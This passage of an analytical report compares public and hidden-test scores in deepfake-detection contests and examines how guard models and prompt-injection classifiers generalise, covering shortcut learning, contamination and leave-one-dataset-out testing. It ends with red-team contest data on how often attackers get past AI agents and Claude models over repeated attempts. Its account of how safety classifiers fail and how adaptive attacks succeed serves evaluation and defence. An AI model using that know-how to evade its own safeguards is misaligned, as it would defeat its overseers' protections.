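| walk_at_zoo | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.451 |
| Mean AUC | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.774 |

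Scores worsened by 0.04 on average in the first step and by a further 0.12 in the second. The first figure is an upper estimate of the reuse gap because it also includes the effect of 20 unfamiliar people, though new faces are a mild change. A check by the organisers narrows the estimate. They had the top three teams retrain their models three times and scored the results on the public set. Each team's best retrained version came within 0.02 of its leaderboard score. Lucky training runs therefore probably explain at most about half of the 0.03 to 0.05 that these teams lost in the first step.

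Results varied widely between teams in the second step, and without walk_at_zoo the average would be 0.07 instead of 0.12. That team's detector was the best of the eight on new faces but worse than chance on the app and YouTube clips, where it flagged 83% of the genuine ones. The detector from jiachenlei had the lowest public score, but its score did not drop in either step. Both teams had trained on Meta's challenge data among other collections. walk_at_zoo had used more collections than jiachenlei, so training on more sources did not prevent a drop in this case.

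The three teams with the highest public scores finished in the last three places among the eight. The rank correlation between public and final private scores was about −0.55. With only eight entries, that could easily be chance, and comparing only finalists leaves out the weak detectors that would have scored badly on both the public and private data. In Meta's contest, Dolhansky and colleagues found that good public scores went with good private scores across all submissions. A public leaderboard can apparently separate good detectors from bad ones without ranking the best ones correctly.

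According to the published error rates, HanChen's winning detector, which flagged every clip scoring above 0.5, had a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 5.5% on the public set, compared with 75% and 16% on the app and YouTube clips. Raising the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 5.5% would have reduced recall further, so the eight-point fall understates the gap at equal false positive rates.

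OPDAI's system returned a score of exactly 0.5 for 23% of the app and YouTube clips. According to Peng and colleagues, such scores mostly come from errors such as finding no face in the video. A better face detector might have closed part of OPDAI's gap without any change to the classifier.

Scores fell less in a 2026 competition whose hidden data differed less from the public data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on photographs of faces degraded by noise, compression, overlays and similar damage. The public and private tests each had 1,000 images, half of them fake, and both drew on the same collection of celebrity footage. The private test added one more way of making fakes and two more kinds of damage. Teams got the public test images only 24 hours before the deadline and could submit once, so they had almost no chance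 to tune their detectors to the score.

The organisers ran the seven leading entries on both tests, and all seven did worse on the private one.

| Team | Public AUC | Private AUC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.005 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.008 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.054 |
| HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.025 |
| acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.045 |
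| Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 | 0.050 |
| Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.080 |

With 500 real and 500 fake images, an AUC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the difference between two tests can easily be off by 0.015 or 0.02. The two smallest drops are within that margin, and the four largest are well outside it. One new forging method and two new kinds of damage lowered the AUC of several good detectors by about 0.05, even though the underlying footage was familiar. The ranking changed only because AntInternational, which had led narrowly on the public test, dropped to third.

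### What an untuned baseline adds

The 2025 DeepID challenge, described by Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, tested detectors of forged identity documents. The organisers gave contestants FantasyID, a set of printed and scanned identity cards with invented personal details and real faces. Some cards had a swapped face or altered text. The organisers tested entries on other FantasyID cards and on 20,000 images of real identity documents that no contestant saw, and the real documents counted for 70% of the final score. They also ran TruFor, an existing detector of image forgeries, as a baseline, which helps to show whether a drop in accuracy came from overfitting or from a harder test.

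| Entry | F1 on FantasyID | F1 on real documents | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.272 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.247 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.181 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.153 |
| TruFor baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.145 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.115 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | −0.076 |

TruFor was trained on other images and never adapted to FantasyID, so the 0.145 fall in its F1 can't come from fitting to the contest's data. If the real documents were about equally hard for every detector, roughly half of Sunlight's fall came from the harder test and the other half, about 0.13, from specialising in FantasyID. Sunlight's training still helped on real documents, where it beat the baseline by 0.06, compared with 0.18 on FantasyID.

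Even the baseline's fall may not be due entirely to a harder test, because F1, unlike AUC, depends on the share of forged documents in the test. A detector that calls everything forged has an F1 of 0.80 if two thirds of the documents are forged, as in the contest's training data, and 0.67 if half of them are. If the two tests had different shares of forged documents, F1 could fall by that much with no change in the detector's ability.

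Korshunov and colleagues state that every method had a lower F1 on the real documents, but their results list UAM-Biometrics at 0.712 on FantasyID and 0.788 on the real documents. This team started from TruFor and, during training, penalised the new model for drifting from the original's internal representation of an image, which may be why the new model kept more of TruFor's general ability. This does not explain the low FantasyID score, but the organisers note that most entries needed a different threshold on that test, which would lower F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

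Sunlight's analysis of the data suggests one way specialising can go wrong. The genuine FantasyID images had a JPEG quality setting of 95 and the forged ones 75. A detector can score well on such data by measuring compression, which does not help it detect forgery in documents photographed by customers. Sunlight noticed the difference and varied the compression during training, so this shortcut does not fully explain its fall, but other contestants may not have taken the same precaution.

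The entries did worse on the private test than on FantasyID even for the part where the organisers used the same face-swapping and text-editing models as in the training data. Korshunov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the move from clean scans to documents photographed with a hand-held camera. Incode, which had trained on about 100,000 identity documents of its own, had the smallest fall of any entry except UAM-Biometrics. When the organisers adapted a text-editing model to real documents and smoothed the edges of its changes, no entry did better than chance.

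### Small public tests

A public leaderboard can also mislead when it scores too few items, even if the public and hidden data are of the same kind. Jigsaw's fourth competition, which ended in 2022, had one of the largest leaderboard reshuffles of any safety contest. Contestants had to rank comments by how toxic they were. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) explains that ranking is appealing because it is often hard to decide whether a comment counts as toxic at all. Jigsaw supplied a validation set but no training data, so contestants chose their own, mostly from Jigsaw's earlier competitions.

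The public leaderboard used about 5% of the test data. When the private scores came out, most of the top 50 finishers rose by more than 1,000 places, according to maze508 (2022), in *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a contestant who finished 40th of 2,302. As in 2018, the change in ranks is a poor measure of overfitting because it does not show whether scores rose or fell.

With a 5% to 95% public-private split, the standard error of the public score is about √19, or 4.4, times that of the private score. If the public part had 500 pairs of comments and the private part 9,500, the score of a model that ordered 75% of all such pairs correctly would have a standard error of 1.9 points on the public part and 0.4 on the private part. If a thousand teams are within two or three points of one another, an error of 1.9 points is enough to change their order substantially.

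In maze508's experiments, simple linear models based on word counts did well on the public leaderboard and badly on the validation set, while transformers, a type of large neural network, did the reverse. This pattern suggests a real difference in the data, but it could still be luck, since similar models tend to get the same items right.

The best evidence on this point comes from the final entries. maze508 submitted an equal mix of three transformers and one linear model, which had neither the best public score nor the best validation score. The linear model improved the private score slightly, which gained at least ten places. The public leaderboard was therefore somewhat informative, but trusting it over the validation set would probably have been a mistake. This fits a small sample better than a different kind of hidden test, although it is only one contestant's experience, without paired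 scores. Any source gap between the contestants' training data and Jigsaw's test comments would have lowered the public and private scores alike, so it would not show up in the reshuffle.

Two contests outside safety show the same two causes more clearly. Bönisch and Losaria found the largest recent differences between public and private Kaggle scores in a contest on closing stock prices and another on predicting a tumour's genetic type from brain scans. In the stock contest, the private scores came from real trading after the deadline, so the data had changed. The tumour contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were barely distinguishable from random guessing. More public test data would have helped in the tumour contest, but in the stock contest it would only have given a more precise measure of performance in the earlier period.

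### The gaps side by side

The table below lists the main comparisons. The rows use different measures, so their gaps cannot be averaged. For log loss, a higher number is worse. For DeepID, the public column gives the score on FantasyID cards, the familiar kind of data. Almost all of the paired scores come from detectors of faked images and video, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is for text classifiers.

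| Contest | What differed in the hidden data | Metric | Public score | Private score | One model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw toxic comments, 2018, winner | Other comments from the same test set | AUC | 0.9890 | 0.9885 | Yes |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2020, headline figures | Half organic internet video | Accuracy as Meta reports it | 82.56% | 65.18% | No, two entrants |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, winner | Organic instead of challenge-made video | Log loss | 0.198 (challenge-made half of the private test) | 0.661 (organic half) | Yes |
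| Deepfake Detection Challenge, winner, tested later | Organic instead of challenge-made video | AUC | 0.984 (challenge-made) | 0.717 (organic) | Yes |
| DFGC 2021, best scores | Videos from Meta's challenge, tested after the contest | AUC | 0.94 | 0.682 | Not necessarily |
| Jigsaw severity, 2022 | The other 95% of the test data | Rank | Over 1,000 places lower for most of the final top 50 | Top 50 | Same teams, ranks only |
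| DFGC 2022, mean of eight | New faces, same forging methods | AUC | 0.935 | 0.894 | Yes, averaged |
| DFGC 2022, mean of eight | Clips from apps and YouTube | AUC | 0.935 | 0.774 | Yes, averaged |
| DFGC 2022, walk_at_zoo | Clips from apps and YouTube | AUC | 0.960 | 0.451 | Yes |
| DFGC 2022, jiachenlei | Clips from apps and YouTube | AUC | 0.867 | 0.874 | Yes, slightly reversed |
| DeepID, 2025, Sunlight | Real identity documents | F1 | 0.991 | 0.719 | Yes |
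| DeepID, 2025, untuned baseline | Real identity documents | F1 | 0.807 | 0.662 | Yes |
| DeepID, 2025, UAM-Biometrics | Real identity documents | F1 | 0.712 | 0.788 | Yes, reversed |
| NTIRE 2026, ShallowReal | One new forging method, two new kinds of damage | AUC | 0.922 | 0.917 | Yes, within chance |
| NTIRE 2026, Hit Virlab | One new forging method, two new kinds of damage | AUC | 0.842 | 0.762 | Yes |

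## Guard models tested on prompts from unfamiliar sources

Text classifiers have seldom been scored on hidden test data, as deepfake detectors were in these contests. To find out how a guard model handles unfamiliar prompts, researchers usually build their own test from public datasets. They first have to check that the classifier hasn't only learned to recognise where a prompt came from.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

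Suppose a developer trains a detector on one dataset of attacks and one of ordinary office email. Only the emails have subject lines and signatures. The detector can label every training item correctly by checking for a signature, and it will do just as well on test items from the same two datasets. But it will miss an attack that arrives inside an email.

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, built a benchmark of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for most of the tests. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. Based on the published sizes, a classifier could be right about 90% of the time just by identifying which dataset each prompt came from and giving that dataset's more common label.

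A prompt's source dataset is easy to recognise. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It used features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into separate components. With the raw activity, it was right 89.1% of the time. An attack detector could therefore use the source dataset as a shortcut, though these results alone don't prove that one does.

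Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *False Sense of Security*. Like Fomin, they studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and its accuracy on held-out items from those datasets was above 98%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests absent from training, the probes caught between 0% and 31%, depending on the language model and the training data. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the familiar data.

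Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these innocent requests correctly. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, so the original phrasing had evidently triggered most of the flags.

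Wang and colleagues trained each of these probes on just two datasets, which is unusually few. Their Llama-3.1-8B probes caught 8% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on the harmful training set, while Fomin's probe for the same model, trained on 16 datasets, caught 43%. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42%, and Fomin's caught 91%. Training on a wider mix of sources seems to help a lot, at least for some kinds of prompt.

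### Leaving out one dataset at a time

LODO makes it impossible to profit from having seen the test source before. The developer withholds each dataset in turn, and the result for one of them is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the i-th dataset, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is the measure, such as accuracy. With K datasets, the developer has to train K classifiers. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the predictions from all the rounds and calculated one AUC.

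In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the held-out dataset works like a private leaderboard because its labels don't influence training. It comes from a different source than the training data, as in the later deepfake contests, so the drop in score mainly estimates the source gap. But no organiser hides the labels, so a developer who compares fifty designs by their LODO scores and reports the best one reintroduces the reuse gap. Fomin did this to a small extent, choosing which layer of a language model to read partly by LODO accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 72% to 82% across the seven settings.

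| Language model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap reported by Fomin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded scores in the last row imply a gap of 16.9.) The four probes' cross-validation scores were within 0.003 of one another, so they didn't show that two of the probes would lose about twice as much as the others. Some of each gap may arise because the pooled AUC compares scores from 17 differently trained classifiers. If one gives generally higher scores than another, the AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well.

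Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy source by source. The first accuracy column below shows results when the probe was trained on other prompts from the same dataset, and the second shows results when it was trained without that dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Official test prompts | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
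| jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% attacks | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Ordinary company email | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% attacks | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% attacks | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so any errors on them are false positives, and the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training. Nearly all the remaining training emails carried an injected instruction, so the probe probably learned to treat email as suspicious. The jayavibhav gap is harder to explain by dataset recognition, because half of that dataset's prompts are attacks and recognizing the source doesn't help label them. The probe must have learned regularities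 within the dataset, such as repeated templates or its makers' idea of what counts as an attack. Across the five datasets with a real mix of attacks and harmless prompts, the average gap was 12.5 points.

The first accuracy column uses prompts from the official test sets, and the second uses prompts from the benchmark's own pool, which Fomin capped at 10,000 for most datasets. If a dataset's official test prompts are easier or harder than the rest, the gap is off by the resulting difference in accuracy. Scoring both probes on the official test set would have avoided this problem. The deepset gap is weak evidence either way, because an accuracy measured on 116 prompts has a standard error of nearly four points.

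The number of sources limits the precision of LODO more than the number of prompts does. Fomin's 95% interval for the Llama AUC is 0.911 to 0.915, but it reflects only the variation from sampling prompts within these 17 sources. Accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Even if the 17 were a random sample of all possible sources, the average of 81% would have a standard error of about four points, and accuracy on any one new source could fall almost anywhere in the observed range. Accuracy also depends on the language model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool responses, while the smaller Qwen probe caught none.

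Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can also overstate accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so withholding one leaves similar prompts in the training data. When Fomin withheld both, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. About a tenth of the benchmark consists of exact duplicates shared between harmless datasets, and when LODO withholds only one copy, the other stays in the training data.

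### Remedies that did not close the gap

If a probe loses accuracy because it relies on the identity of the dataset, then taking that information away should help. Fomin tried seven ways of reducing this reliance or correcting the balance of the training data:

| Remedy | Change in LODO performance, in points |
|---|---|
| Switching off 22 suspected shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Penalising the probe when a second model can tell the datasets apart | +0.4, unstable between runs |
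| Balancing harmful and harmless items | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Giving small datasets moderately more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset evidently also carry information about attacks. The effect of removing them varied widely between sources. Recall rose by 21 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34 on InjecAgent.

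Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts on Llama, meaning features that lost at least half their weight in the classifier when a dataset was removed from the training data. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 met this definition. Removing them changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The size of the gap is well established for these probes, but its mechanism is much less certain. Wang and colleagues' rewritten requests provide better evidence that surface patterns matter, but that evidence comes from probes trained on far less varied data.

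### Newer guard models

A language model fine-tuned as a guard might handle prompts from new sources better than a probe, which is a very simple classifier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for the same 8-billion-parameter guard model trained separately on three datasets, with each version tested on all three. The scores are F1 for harmful prompts, in percent.

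| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

In the first row, the guard trained on Aegis scores 17.6 points lower on ToxicChat than on Aegis. The guard trained on ToxicChat scores only 83.7 on that test, so about 4 of those points reflect a harder test and about 13 reflect the unfamiliar source. Comparing scores down each column separates these two effects for every pair. The six gaps due to unfamiliar sources range from 6 to 15 points and average 10.5.

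Some of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that existing datasets cover different parts of the problem and use inconsistent categories. A guard that has learned one dataset's policy perfectly will therefore be marked wrong on some prompts from another. This is still a loss of performance for an operator with its own policy, though relabelling may fix more of it than collecting new kinds of attack.

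Scores fall much further when the format of the input changes. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guard models on ATBench, a set of records of AI agents using tools. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 66 to 86 on eight standard tests of prompts and replies, but 10 on ATBench. PolicyGuard-4B, a model built to detect violations of a stated policy, scored 88 on the matching benchmark and 7 on ATBench.

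Pham and colleagues then trained the small Qwen3Guard further on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, including agent records. Its ATBench score rose to 66, though it had not trained on that benchmark, and its scores on the standard tests moved by about a point at most. So a model of that size can do better on ATBench, and most of the original shortfall came from the unfamiliar format. Calling the whole 57-point difference overstatement would still be unfair, since Qwen3Guard's developers built it for prompts and replies.

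### Earlier results from hate-speech detection

Hate speech researchers found the same problem years before guard models existed. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a 2019 comparison of four datasets found that macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, fell by 2 to 30 points when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Two other models lost more than 30 points, but mistakes had inflated their original scores. In one case, the developers had extracted features from the training and test data together. In the other, they had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets.

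*Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an algorithm whose F-score dropped to 0.1 when other researchers tested it on Wikipedia comments. The algorithm's training data had a strong user bias, which lets a classifier learn who wrote a post instead of what the post expresses.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that training on a combination of datasets made models more robust even when the total amount of data stayed the same. These models are too old for their accuracy gaps to be a good guide to the size of today's, but the sources of error have hardly changed.

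### Test items in the training data

Contamination raises a score more directly than a shortcut does, and it can happen without a leak. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector trained on prompts built from shared templates. Its accuracy was 100% on a random tenth of the data, but 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. Accuracy was 75.5% on a test made up mostly of three attack types absent from training. The drop combines the effects of removing near-copies and adding new kinds of attack.

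Sometimes a whole benchmark ends up in the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, matched the text of six public benchmarks against the training data of their own Polish safety classifier. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in the PL-Guard benchmark, because they had earlier added its test set as an ordinary source. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard, and between 0.56 and 0.67 on four benchmarks from which they had removed all exact matches.

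The difference between 0.997 and those scores would be a poor estimate of the effect of contamination. One of the four benchmarks counts profane posts as acceptable if moderators left them up. The classifier flagged 86% of these, compared with 5.5% of the safe text in its own validation data. Another benchmark is a machine translation with doubtful labels. Górski and colleagues sensibly dropped PL-Guard from their results.

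A third kind of contamination occurs before detector training begins. *Gate AI* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector, points out that the public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any modern language model, and so of any detector built on one. Like a private leaderboard, LODO can't detect this, because the language model may already have been trained on the withheld prompts.

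The usual check for overlap between training and test data looks for long runs of identical words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), for example, compared a guard model's training data with two benchmarks and found many shared single words and short phrases, but no shared run of ten words or more. This rules out little beyond verbatim copies. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, scanned Russian and English versions of the same collection of attacks and found that 27.1% of the Russian items and 0.07% of the English items overlapped with their training data, although the English items were translations of the same originals.

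Oblakov and colleagues also measured how much the overlap affected their guard model's scores, which few developers do. In the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, 21.3% of the test prompts overlapped with the model's training data. Removing the 199 exact matches left F1 at 0.823, while removing every prompt that shared half its text with the training data lowered it to 0.809. On the other benchmarks, F1 changed by at most 0.017. The largest change was a drop in recall from 0.806 to 0.784 on a set of attacks, but the removed prompts included an entire attack family that may simply have been easy to detect. The method can't measure the effect of overlap on the Russian collection because the guard missed only 4 of its 4,417 attacks, too few to reveal a difference.

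The same guard model did far worse on one kind of new data. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development began and scored the finished model on them once. It caught 91% of the attacks, slightly more than on the two development sets, but it flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on those sets. The replies were in-character role-play, which probably resembled a successful jailbreak. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% interval is 45%. This model's performance fell much more on an unfamiliar kind of reply than it did when contaminated items were removed.

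### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may explain the drops but says the test can't prove it.

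Part of the fall in accuracy comes from a change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard model that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of 32 points, even though it behaved the same way on both. Recall on the harmful prompts doesn't depend on this mix. Young does not report it separately for public and new prompts, but the published accuracies determine it to within a few points. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

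| Guard model | Fall in accuracy, in points | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
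| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the mix accounts for about 24 of the 26 points, and the model's recall hardly changed. For Qwen3Guard, the mix accounts for almost nothing, and the model's recall fell by more than 50 points.

Granite Guardian 3.2's small gap is also weak evidence of quality, because a classifier with little accuracy to lose tends to have a small gap. The model caught about half of the harmful prompts in both groups and flagged 34% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts while flagging 12% of the harmless ones, so it was probably the better guard on new data despite its much larger gap.

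Young puts the margin of error for the 145 new prompts at plus or minus 8.2 points. Qwen3Guard's fall is too large to be explained by chance, but Granite Guardian 3.2's whole gap is within that margin. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the prompts were based on ideas from one study about what would work and came in batches of as few as ten.

The new prompts differed in kind from the public ones. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a supposed vendor asks about the process for accessing a company's database. Across all the models, 97% of verdicts on prompts with this kind of business framing were wrong. Even a guard model with no exposure to public benchmarks would probably have made more errors on the new prompts than on the public ones.

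Some of the labels are also disputable. Young's examples of attacks include a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died, and a request to describe how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. A set of "boundary cases" includes the question of which household chemicals should never be mixed. The models got 89% of verdicts on that set wrong, nearly always by letting a prompt through, as many people would want. Young reports high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they could agree and still apply a stricter policy than the guard model's developer intended. Disputed labels could fully explain Qwen3Guard's fall only if about 80 to 90 of the 135 prompts labelled harmful were harmless. That seems too many, but the examples make it plausible that a fair number are.

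Prompt difficulty and labeling don't explain the change in ranking as easily. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall on the public prompts but fell behind WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 on the new ones, even though all three faced the same prompts and labels. Its accuracy fell by 12 points more than WildGuard's and 19 more than Granite's. If contamination or close fitting to public benchmarks explains any of the 57-point drop, it most likely explains this excess. But the excess could also come from a narrower definition of harm in Qwen3Guard's training.

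### Separating contamination from difficulty

A developer who can retrain a guard model could measure the effect of contamination with an experiment that nobody in this literature seems to have run. The developer randomly splits the harmful items of a public test set into halves, A and B, then trains two copies of the guard on the same base data, adding A to one and B to the other. Let s be the copies' average recall on the half they trained on, and u their average recall on the other half. Both averages cover the same items, so difficulty cancels out, and s − u is the effect of contamination.

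The next step needs new prompts. Writers who don't know the models' results produce them, and annotators label old and new prompts shuffled together, without knowing which are which. Let v be the two copies' recall on the new prompts. A third copy trains on the base data plus some of the new prompts, as many as the others received from the old set, and w is its recall on the rest. The whole fall then splits into

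s − v = (s − u) + (u − w) + (w − v)

The first bracket is contamination. The second compares copies that are each tested on the source they were trained on, so it measures how much harder the new prompts are. The third is the source gap. If s were 91%, u 86%, w 60% and v 34% (invented numbers), the 57-point fall would consist of 5 points of contamination, 26 of difficulty and 26 of source gap. As before, the comparison has to hold the false positive rate fixed.

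Harmless prompts need as much care as harmful ones. If every new attack mentions a database and no harmless prompt does, the third copy can learn to detect the word "database" instead of the attack, and w will be too high. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) addresses this with matched sets for prompt-injection detectors, in which the same kinds of documents and tool calls appear with and without an injected instruction.

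An outsider who has only the finished model can't compute s − u. The nearest substitute is to collect prompts from one continuing source, such as a forum where people share jailbreaks, and compare the model's recall on prompts from before and after its training ended. A sudden drop at that date would point to contamination, while a gradual decline would suggest that the attacks were changing. The test needs far more than 145 prompts. With 145 on each side of the date and a recall of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points, as large as the contamination effect in the invented example. With 2,000 on each side, it is about 1.3 points.

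## Red-team competitions and attackers who adapt

The people who wrote the prompts in these tests mostly could not see what a classifier caught and then try again. Real attackers can often reword a request after a refusal and reuse whatever worked after a success. Recall on a fixed set of attacks is therefore an upper limit on recall against attackers who adapt, as long as they could have sent the same attacks. They could start with that set and use the classifier's responses to find attacks that work better. The limit can fail if the fixed set contains only attacks that have already beaten some other system, which can be harder to catch than anything an ordinary attacker would come up with.

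In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, an organiser of red-team contests argued that tests without adaptive attacks give a false sense of security. Organisers have an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers have reached it too. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one and got past most of them, although many of the original tests had found almost no successful attacks.

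### Success over repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a month-long contest in which people tried to make AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email) break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) counts 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes, or about 3.3% per attempt. If each attempt independently succeeded at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 29% over 10 attempts and 97% over 100.

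The same formula applies to a guard model if every harmful prompt it misses gets a harmful answer.

| Recall per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Attempts are not really independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when some targets are much harder than others. For example, if attacks succeed a third of the time against one target in ten and never against the other nine, the overall rate is 3.3%. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen target is then about 10%, not the 97% the formula gives. The formula also overestimates when attackers repeat nearly the same attack, because whatever stopped it once will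 probably stop it again.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt on the later Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on.

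The formula underestimates the success rate when attackers learn from their failures, or when a skilled attacker's chance per attempt is well above the average for all participants. Because the formula can err in either direction, measuring success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts is much more informative than applying it to a single rate.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic offers the best case for comparing automated tests with contest results because it has published both for the same kind of guard model. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

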